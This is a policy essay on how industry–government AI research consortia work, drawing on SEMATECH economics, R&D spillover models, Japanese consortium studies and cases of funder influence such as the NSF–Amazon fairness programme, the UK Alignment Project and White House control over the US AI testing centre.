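In The Fulcrum, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls for a "SEMATECH for AI". He wants companies, universities and non-profits to work together on research the market neglects, including alternatives to large language models and better tests of what models can do. His main concern is American leadership in AI, so only the work on tests clearly overlaps with safety. The consortium would have a narrow purpose and substantial private funding, share its results widely, and close when its work was done.

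SEMATECH's history supports the case for private funding, since members who pay have a reason to send good staff and demand results. It gives less reason to expect a consortium to close on time, because federal funding continued for about four years past its planned end and SEMATECH kept operating after the funding stopped. Frazier also wants the government to bring companies together and then not interfere. DARPA mostly did so, but its early demand for outside research led SEMATECH to the work its members later valued most.

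The advisory council's 1989 report named three conditions that had made SEMATECH possible: wide agreement that the industry mattered, active participation by its largest companies, and technical goals far enough from finished products for rivals to cooperate but close enough to be useful within a few years. AI arguably meets the first condition and could meet the second. Whether it meets the third depends on the research topic, since shared testing software fits well but commercially valuable training methods do not.

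SEMATECH's work with suppliers suggests one way to organise such testing, though this too is an inference. A consortium could pay independent organisations to build tests, and developers could run them on unreleased models and report the tests' flaws, as four chip makers did with GCA's machines. Developers would get better tests than each could build alone, and the test builders would learn from systems they cannot normally see. Developers could still ignore an unwelcome result.

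Antitrust law might be an obstacle again. Felstead doesn't discuss SEMATECH, but he argues that uncertainty about the law discourages AI companies from working together on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, and he suggests fear of regulators may have been one reason. The successor to the 1984 law could cover joint testing and research, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. SEMATECH's members never needed protection for such agreements, because they wanted to make more chips. AI developers would need it if they agreed to pause work on a dangerous kind of model, and Felstead proposes that Congress add a narrow, temporary exemption for pauses that address a specific risk.

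## When joint research raises or lowers total research effort

Lenient antitrust treatment of joint research is easiest to justify if cooperation leads companies to do more research that benefits the public. Economists have shown that cooperation can also lead them to do less. The outcome depends largely on how much of each company's research spills over to its rivals, and on whether the companies decide together how much research to do.

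### A model of two rivals

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two companies that sell the same product. Each company first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its cost of making each unit. Then the two compete by choosing how much to produce. The economists compared companies that choose their research separately with companies that choose it jointly to maximise their combined profit. In both cases the companies remain rivals in the market.

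The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total amount the two companies produce. Company i has a unit cost of A − xᵢ − βxⱼ and pays γxᵢ²/2 for its research.

- **a** is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether, and **b** is how fast the price falls as the companies sell more.
- **A** is the unit cost before any research.
- **xᵢ** is the company's own research, measured by how much it lowers the company's unit cost, and **xⱼ** is its rival's research.
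- **β** is the spillover, between 0 and 1. At 0.2, a company gets a fifth of the benefit of its rival's research for free.
- **γ** is how expensive research is. Because x is squared, doubling the research quadruples the bill.

Once the research is done, company i's best output is:

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The last term, which gives the effect of a rival's research on company i, is the important one. Each unit of the rival's research lowers company i's cost by β, but it also lowers the rival's own cost by a full unit, which makes the rival a tougher competitor. In this model, a change in a company's own cost affects its output twice as much as an equal change in its rival's cost, so the net effect is 2β − 1. The rival's research helps company i if β is above one half and hurts it if β is below one half.

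Working back to the research decision gives these levels of research for each company:

Separate: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

A company that decides alone considers only its own profit, which gives the factor 2 − β. Companies that decide together also consider the effect on each other's profit, which adds 2β − 1 and brings the factor to 1 + β. The two factors are equal when β is one half. When β is higher, each company's research benefits its rival, and a joint decision raises research because it takes that benefit into account. When β is lower, the research harms the rival, so companies that decide together do less of it.

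### A worked example

Suppose a is 20 and A is 10, so that a − A is 10, with b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover (β) | Research decision | Research per company | Fall in unit cost | Total output | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separate | 2.63 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | Joint | 1.59 | 1.90 | 7.94 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | Separate | 1.75 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | Joint | 3.13 | 5.63 | 10.42 | 17.4 |

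At the higher spillover, cooperation raises research by nearly 80%, and customers get more of the product at a lower price. At the lower spillover, cooperation cuts research by 40% and raises the price. The companies make more profit by cooperating in both cases, so their willingness to join a consortium is poor evidence that it will increase research.

Even the better arrangement produces less research than would be best for customers and companies together. At a spillover of 0.2, the best level would be 4.69 units per company. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin found a shortfall at every level of spillover, so public money may have a role whether or not companies cooperate.

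They also considered companies that cooperate on production as well as research. With a spillover of 0.8, such companies would each do 3.78 units of research, more than in any row of the table, because they would keep more of the gain. But together they would produce only 8.40 units, less than if they had not cooperated. This supports the legal distinction between joint research and agreements to restrict output.

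### Sharing results without sharing the decision

In the example, cooperation leaves the spillover unchanged. Real consortium members usually share their results, which raises it. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that spillover is also higher for general, pre-competitive research than for work on a specific product. They also suggested that integrated laboratories could bring it to 1, meaning each company benefits fully from the other's work.

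Suppose the companies with a spillover of 0.2 agree to share all their results but still set their research budgets separately. Each company's research falls from 2.63 to 1.43 units because it can rely on the other's results, and unit costs fall by slightly less than they did without the agreement. If the companies also set their budgets together, research rises to 4 units each and unit costs fall by 8. *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang's economic study of the chip consortium, reports that later models also favour combining shared results with joint budgets.

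The US consortium is closer to an arrangement with separate budgets. Its template puts inventions in the public domain, and members largely decide for themselves how much staff time to contribute. SEMATECH's compulsory dues were closer to a joint budget, although its members also continued their own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two companies that do joint research and their own research at the same time. In that model the two kinds of research reinforce each other, and joint research makes up 20% to 80% of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are high.

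A joint budget also has to be enforceable. At a spillover of 0.8, each company in the example promises 3.13 units of research and earns 17.4 if both keep their promise. If one secretly cuts its research to 1.88, its profit rises to 18.7, while its partner's falls to 14.8, less than the partner would have earned without an agreement. SEMATECH had accountants certify its members' contributions, but it is much harder to check whether a company has lent a consortium its best engineers for a day a week.

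### What SEMATECH did to its members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' R&D spending. Spending should rise if the consortium committed members to high-spillover research that they would otherwise have left to others, and fall if members shared work they had previously duplicated.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, from 1970 to 1993. Only six of the 14 SEMATECH members were in the sample, which left out diversified companies such as IBM. They compared research spending as a percentage of sales, controlling for each company's age, its previous spending, its lasting differences from other companies, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

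They estimated that membership lowered this percentage by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. In 1991, the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. Adding back 1.4 points gives about $2.5 billion, so the estimated reduction was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research by all the companies in the sample. Members' average still rose after SEMATECH began, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but the non-members' average rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

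Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that if non-members increased their research to keep up with SEMATECH, members would appear to have cut theirs even if they had changed nothing. The profit results are also hard to reconcile with Irwin and Klenow's preferred explanation, that members saved money by avoiding duplicated work. Those savings alone should have raised profits by about as much as research spending fell, but members' return on sales rose by five to seven percentage points relative to non-members, several times the estimated saving. A weaker dollar and a trade agreement with Japan also helped American chip makers in those years, and may have helped the large companies in SEMATECH more than others. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

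Flamm and Wang re-examined the data and found that the published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and that one estimated fall of 1.04 points should have been 0.01 points. An estimate that gave more weight to companies with more assets still showed a fall of 1.53 points. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors.

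Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the period to 1998, but their estimates changed considerably with the choice of companies, years and statistical method, and most had large margins of error. Flamm and Wang concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

### Why lower spending is hard to interpret

Even with a precise estimate, we could not tell whether the reduction was good. Suppose two chip makers each plan to spend $10 million testing the same machine. If a consortium tests it once and shares the report, total spending falls from $20 million to $10 million, and each company learns as much as it would have from its own test. Suppose instead that two companies each plan to spend $5 million developing a process to gain an advantage over the other, and they agree to drop both projects. Spending again falls by $10 million,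 but nobody learns anything.

Sharing research can also increase total spending. Flamm and Wang describe companies that must complete some preliminary research before they can begin their own projects. Suppose the preliminary work costs $6 million, and each of two companies would then spend another $5 million on its own project and earn $10 million from the result. Neither would start alone, because it would spend $11 million to earn $10 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $8 million and makes a profit. Total research spending rises from zero to $16 million because the companies avoid duplicating the preliminary work.

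Whether joint research raises or lowers total effort affects the case for subsidizing it. Irwin and Klenow argued that companies need no subsidy to share duplicated work, since sharing it saves them money. Flamm and Wang replied that an invention can be worth more to society than to its inventor even when nobody copies it, because the inventor cannot charge each user the full value of using it. A subsidy might then be justified, depending on the particular research.

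### What members gained

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of projects SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This measure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to pay its dues, but it does not show whether total research rose, because the study did not measure the members' own research spending. The study also did not estimate the return to society.

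Members can earn a good return on a subsidised project even when its total cost exceeds their benefits. Suppose a project costs $10 million, taxpayers pay half, and members receive $8 million in benefits. The members earn a 60% return on their $5 million, but the project is worth its full cost only if other people gain at least $2 million. A sample of completed projects may also overstate returns if SEMATECH had abandoned its less promising ones.

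There is some evidence that others did gain. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but barely moved for specialist chip makers such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to benefit too. These price movements suggest that the results spread beyond the companies that paid for them, and that Irwin and Klenow's sample left out some of the members that gained most.

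### Evidence from many consortia in Japan

Learning which features make consortia successful requires studying more than one. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) used data on about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in the technologies each consortium targeted and compared them with those of similar companies that had not joined.

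When the economists allowed for lasting differences between companies and between consortia, they found an increase of about 5%, measured by US patents. Simple comparisons had suggested large gains, but strong companies are more likely to join consortia, and governments tend to sponsor research in fields that are already growing. The economists used US patents as a rough test of quality because Japanese companies usually applied for them only for their better ideas.

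Ownership rules seem to have affected when companies patented their research. The government usually assigned patents from a consortium's research to the consortium itself. Members' lead over non-members in patenting levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that companies were delaying their patents until they could own them. The US consortium's public-domain rule may have a similar effect.

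To estimate the potential for spillover, the economists measured how similar the members' patents were across technical fields, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company with 30 chip patents and 40 display patents would score 0.96 against one with 40 and 30, while a company with only chip patents would score 0 against one with only display patents. Many companies had joined several consortia, so the economists could compare the same company's results with different partners. An increase of 0.2 in similarity, about one standard deviation between consortia, was associated with roughly 24% more American patents in the target field, with a margin of error from about 10% to 40%.

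Members that competed in the same product markets did worse in most comparisons, as theory predicts, but this result was often too weak to distinguish from chance. Consortia that did more basic research did considerably better, but that finding comes from a survey of research managers, and those who knew how a project had turned out may have described its aims to fit the outcome. Budget size made little measurable difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara took this as a sign that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but they usually had to assume that members shared the budget equally, and errors in that assumption could hide a real effect.

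The Japanese results give the leading AI developers a reason to expect joint research to go well, because they use similar techniques, and a weaker reason to expect it to go poorly, because they sell competing products. The results are less encouraging for the US consortium as a whole, because some members, such as a law firm and a chip maker, share little technical knowledge. Patents would also be a poor measure of the consortium's work, because a better test for dangerous capabilities may never lead to a patent.

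### Where safety research does not fit the model

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a company does research to lower its own costs. Safety research may instead mainly benefit the public, by preventing harm. Suppose only a tenth of the research benefit reaches the companies as lower costs, and the rest goes to the public. With the model's formulas adapted to this case and a spillover of 0.8, separate research falls from 1.75 units to 0.13, and joint research from 3.13 to 0.20. Cooperation still increases research by about half, but even joint research is far below the 1.75 units the companies would do separately if they received the full benefit.

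In the model, a rival's success also hurts a firm, because a rival with lower costs takes its customers. Safety may be different if one developer's accident would bring strict regulation or public distrust on the whole industry, because every developer would then gain when its rivals become safer. In that case, a joint decision could raise research even when spillover is well below one half. This would not apply to safety features that attract customers to a product, such as reliability, because they are much more like lower costs.

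Another assumption, that more output is always good for society, may not hold for AI. If research halves the accidents per million uses of an AI system, but use of the system triples, total accidents rise by 50%. Society might still be better off if the accidents were minor and the uses valuable, but nobody could tell that from the amount of research or the size of the market.

In safety testing, repeating another team's work is often the only way to find a mistake, as the international network found with Singapore's first mathematics score. The argument that sharing saves money assumes that this repetition is a waste. If a consortium replaced three testing teams with one, its members would spend less and could report just as many tests, but they would have no separate results to compare and so could miss such errors.

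## Who influences the research: companies, funders and governments

A partnership can increase the amount of research and still steer it away from results its backers would dislike. Backers can steer research by choosing the questions, controlling access to models or money, or controlling publication.

| Route | What would show influence | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Topics awkward for a backer disappear from the agenda when it joins, or when a government changes | A call for proposals written without the backer |
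| Controlling access to models or money | Critics lose grants or access, while equally good researchers who avoid criticism keep theirs | Outside reviewers, long grants and access agreed in advance |
| Controlling publication | Finished work stays unpublished, or a backer has the findings changed | A right to publish after a short, fixed review |

Influence is hard to prove because sponsors and researchers often want the same thing. The most useful evidence would come from proposals that could embarrass a sponsor. Suppose outside reviewers rate 40 proposals as excellent, ten of them would examine the sponsor's own products, and there is money for 20. If the sponsor's interests made no difference, about five of the ten would be funded on average, and the chance of one or none being funded would be about 0.4%. Outsiders can seldom run this test because they would need to see the rejected proposals.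 The test would also miss researchers who never wrote such a proposal because they expected it to fail.

### Amazon and the NSF fairness programme

In 2019 NSF began a grant programme with Amazon on fairness in AI. Amazon sold some of the systems that critics called unfair. VentureBeat reported that an MIT study had found Amazon's image-recognition service unreliable at determining the sex of people with darker skin. Amazon disputed the finding. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the service had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots.

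Sources differ on how much NSF and Amazon committed to their joint program on fairness in AI. ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness in Artificial* said the partners would commit up to $10 million each over three years, while VentureBeat reported up to $10 million without the word "each". The first call for proposals, NSF (2019), offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects and did not specify Amazon's share. Winners learned their project's funding split only after NSF had selected them. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says the award amounts on NSF's website leave out Amazon's share.

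NSF kept Amazon out of the selection of proposals. The company could not take part in the reviews, observe them or see the proposals. It received only summary figures, such as the number of proposals received and the number in each rating category. Amazon's researchers could, however, advise a project if the grantee agreed. The charitable funders of NSF's later safety programme could observe the reviews but not join projects.

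Amazon had more power after the selection. It paid its share through its own contract or gift, which it managed as it saw fit. It could ask for phone calls, on-site reviews and reports in its own format, although grantees were to keep confidential information out of them. Each project had to budget for two meetings a year, one of them in Seattle, Amazon's home city.

Grantees had to publish all their results promptly, delaying only to file patent applications, and release their code under an open-source licence. The call excluded licences such as the GPL, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share its code too. Amazon, like any other company, could therefore build the results into a closed product. Grantees needed both funders' consent for any exception.

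Amazon's influence is hardest to rule out in the choice of research questions. According to the call, the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Each project had to show computational innovation, and NSF expected project leaders to have expertise in computer science. A team could easily propose a less biased face-recognition program under these terms, but a sociologist who wanted to ask whether the police should use face recognition at all would have struggled to meet them. Amazon may not have asked for these terms, since a computing directorate at NSF might well have written the same call on its own.

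### Benkler's criticism and NSF's reply

The most prominent critic was Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, Benkler (2019) accepted that companies' input was essential but argued that they must not keep the power to "frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted public money, peer review and openness to civil society. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?* reproduces the opening of his article, which lists the NSF programme alongside Facebook's $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich and an ethics board that Google dissolved within about a week of forming it.

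AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) printed NSF's reply. The agency repeated that Amazon would not select proposals, that the results would be open, and that Amazon's researchers could join a project only with the grantee's consent. It also said that many other companies and agencies cared about fairness and would benefit from the work.

This is a good answer to a charge of favouritism, but Benkler's main complaint was about who frames the research. NSF did not say who drafted the call or what Amazon contributed to it. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* presented a practical framing as an advantage, because companies could quickly apply research based on real-world data and systems. Benkler could reply that he was worried about questions being framed for a company's convenience.

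Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that Amazon should just give NSF the money, and that the arrangement let the company "piggyback on the NSF's peer review process". A direct gift would have removed the separate contracts and reports, but NSF could still have written a call for proposals that a large donor would like.

The programme made awards for at least three years. NSF (2021) set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million for a later round, and Amazon Science announced 13 winning proposals in 2022. Some of that work aimed to make speech recognition more accessible, which could help people whom the technology serves badly as well as Amazon, which sells voice assistants. The choice of topic therefore doesn't show whether Amazon's interests affected the selection.

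### What evidence from other industries can show

VentureBeat compared the programme with earlier cases of corporate sponsorship. Tobacco companies became major funders of medical science in the 1950s, on the advice of a public relations firm. Coca-Cola and other soft drink makers spent millions on studies that questioned the link between their products and obesity. VentureBeat thought AI had so far avoided most of this interference because the field was young.

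These cases show that sponsors sometimes use research to protect a product, but not how often, because people remember scandals better than ordinary grants. To measure the effect in AI, researchers would have to compare company-funded and independently funded studies of similar systems. Suppose 60 of 100 company-funded studies find a type of system safe, and only 45 of 100 independent ones do. Company pressure could explain the gap, but so could companies choosing researchers who already held favourable views, or paying for tests that the systems were likely to pass. Keeping sponsors out of peer review does little to prevent either practice.

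### OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, a large enough share to give the company influence if the rules allowed it. OpenAI joined after the UK institute had written the agenda and reviewed the first round of proposals, which protected that round from its influence. Amazon and Anthropic backed the fund from the beginning, so the timing offers no protection from theirs. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to fund a project that threatened its interests. The project would then need money from another backer.

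A second round would be a harder test of OpenAI's influence. The company would already be a backer when the institute wrote the call, and the staff would know that the fund could shrink by a fifth if OpenAI left. They might favour topics that OpenAI would like without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI's view of who should do which research also affects the choice of questions. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that leading developers are in a unique position to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing, and it saw independent researchers as especially valuable for exploratory and conceptual ideas. This fairly describes who has which resources, but dividing the work this way would leave developers to examine their own most advanced models. The institute's broader agenda includes AI control and benchmark design, but grantees who want to test a company's newest model still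 depend on that company for access.

The published rules on conflicts of interest are limited, and disclosure does not compensate for this. UK AISI's website lists the fund's advisers with their academic and research posts, but without declarations of interest. The list omits Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board and Bengio's link to LawZero. By contrast, applicants must declare any other funding for their project.

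The fund also decides on publication restrictions case by case and has no general public rule that lets grantees publish whatever they find. In its answers to applicants, UK AISI set no deadline after which a team could publish over a funder's objection. The funding agreement that winners sign may settle this. Even so, the NSF programme, unlike the Alignment Project, told applicants before they applied that they would have to publish promptly.

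### Congress and NIST's planned research awards

Outside organisations other than companies might also steer a government's research. On 14 December 2023, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House science committee, led a letter to NIST's director about the new US centre. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported their concern that the centre might fund outside organisations whose research would not be transparent.

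The planned partner was the RAND Corporation, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The article described RAND as an influential think tank with ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money it has. The lawmakers criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for the money and complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy".

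NIST said it would respond to the letter through the appropriate channels. Five days after the letter, it asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, although AIPressRoom noted that this may not have been a response.

An open competition would have answered the complaint about favouritism, but it would have done less about a deeper problem the lawmakers also raised, the "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define and measure AI safety. Reviewers who think mainly of biological weapons will probably give a low score to a study of discrimination in hiring, while reviewers who think mainly of discrimination will probably give it a high one. Whoever appoints the reviewers would therefore have decided much of the result, even if every reviewer was honest.

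The US consortium had a dispute of this kind before it opened. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society recalls the November 2023 workshop at which NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to cover bias and discrimination in every other group as well. NIST did not, and it turned the proposed group into the one on safety and security. This is one participant's account and does not identify who wanted the change, but it suggests that NIST had settled an important part of the agenda before any member signed an agreement.

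### Governments as funders and employers

Governments can also change the questions openly, as the American and British governments have done. NIST's 2025 amendment dropped "AI safety" from the skills it sought in consortium members. When the UK institute changed its name that February, it said it would no longer focus on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. An elected government has a better claim than a company to set research priorities, but researchers who study bias lose a potential supporter either way.

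Governments also control research through funding and staffing. Meyer described reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly people still on probation. Most of the US centre's staff were on probation because the centre was so new. Such cuts can end a line of research even if nobody in government objects to its findings.

### The White House and the US centre

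In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun to ask why. It had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year.

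An earlier Hindustan Times article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The White House also had the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued to test models internally. This account also relies on unnamed people, but it describes direct control of publication, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a new reporting line.

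Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thought that treating model safety as a national security issue would increase secrecy and draw attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The article gives no example of the White House changing a finding.

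Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument for such a small organisation, which would have only about a quarter of what the UK institute receives even if its budget doubled. Keeping some results secret is also reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But the centre can withhold the technical details of dangerous tests without stopping publication altogether.

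OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Hindustan Times reported that companies including OpenAI had urged officials to preserve the centre's power. Developers may value a competent public tester. They may also prefer a civilian body they know to security agencies, which analysts thought could slow their releases. Either way, a company's support for the centre is not evidence that the centre is independent of that company.

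NIST had also left finished work unpublished before the 2026 halt. In October 2024, researchers at a conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems, including one built on Meta's Llama model, in an exercise organised by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, as well as weaknesses in NIST's guidance on AI risk. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reported that NIST completed a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not release it after President Trump took office. It was one of several documents that NIST withheld because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended a similar testing exercise, which suggests that the administration did not object to the subject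 itself.

### What developers contribute

Defenders of company involvement usually argue that independent researchers lack the resources to work alone. In a 2019 draft plan for American AI research, quoted by VentureBeat, the Computing Community Consortium said that universities lacked the "massive resources" of the big technology companies, including unique datasets, specialised computing and trained engineers. OpenAI makes much the same point about alignment in its comments on access to advanced models.

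This defence is convincing for tests of unreleased models, which nobody can run without the developer's help. It is weak for research that doesn't need a company's model, such as a complexity theorist's work on debate. The research that most needs companies' help is therefore also the research that could embarrass them most. The Associated Press noted that AI developers can limit what independent evaluation firms see, or stop using them. An evaluator who depends on one developer for both income and access has a strong reason to avoid offending it.

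Developers can supply resources without choosing the research questions, even when the research can't be done without them. Under the NSF programme, Amazon could offer software and computing, which grantees could decline. Benkler wanted governments to go further and require companies to put data in protected databases for publicly funded researchers. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to give any team chosen by outside reviewers access to its models for a fixed period. The developer would still need some protection for its trade secrets, and disputes about them could delay the work.

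Excluding companies altogether would also have a drawback, because less money would be available for research. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is enough for about 12 average grants, so without it the fund might have supported 48 projects instead of 60. The fund would still produce more independent research with the money if the company's presence led two or three teams to avoid an awkward question, but less if it led 15 teams to do so. There is no public evidence that it has affected any team.

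### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | NSF and Amazon, 2019 | Alignment Project, first round | US consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Yes, for US universities and non-profits | Yes, worldwide | Open applications to join, but NIST sets the tasks |
| Outside reviewers | Usually three to ten per proposal | For shortlisted proposals only | None for grants, since it awards none |
| Disclosure | NSF's share of each award | Separate amounts for two of 16 backers | A list of members but few records of their work |
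| Publication rights | Prompt publication required | Decided case by case | Joint publication first, under the 2023 template |
| Multi-year money | Up to three years | Usually up to two years, with no similar programme likely in 2026 | No grants |

Open calls and outside reviewers make it harder for funders to reward friends, but they take effect only after someone has chosen the research questions. A funder could help with this by publishing a draft call for comment, including from people who study the harm that AI systems cause. It could also identify the passages a corporate partner suggested, which would have let readers of the NSF call judge how much of it came from Amazon.

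Disclosure lets outsiders look for influence, though it does not prevent it. If every award listed its backers and how much each paid, a researcher could compare the findings of projects with and without company money. Publishing this information takes little effort, but neither of the two grant programmes in the table does it fully.

Publication rights are probably the most valuable protection for an individual researcher, because without them a funder can suppress a result even if every other safeguard has worked. These rights also need to cover criticism of the partnership itself. A member of the US consortium can publish a paper after review, but may describe the consortium only in words that NIST has approved.

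Long grants make the other rights easier to use. A team with a one-year grant has to look for its next one around the time it gets its first results, and may be tempted to soften those results if they embarrass a major funder. A team with two years of salaries left can publish before it has to apply for more money.

None of these rules would have helped the US centre, because its staff work for the government and have no grant agreement. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within a set time, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The White House could still choose the centre's leaders and influence which models it tests, but could not stop publication altogether without a change in the law.
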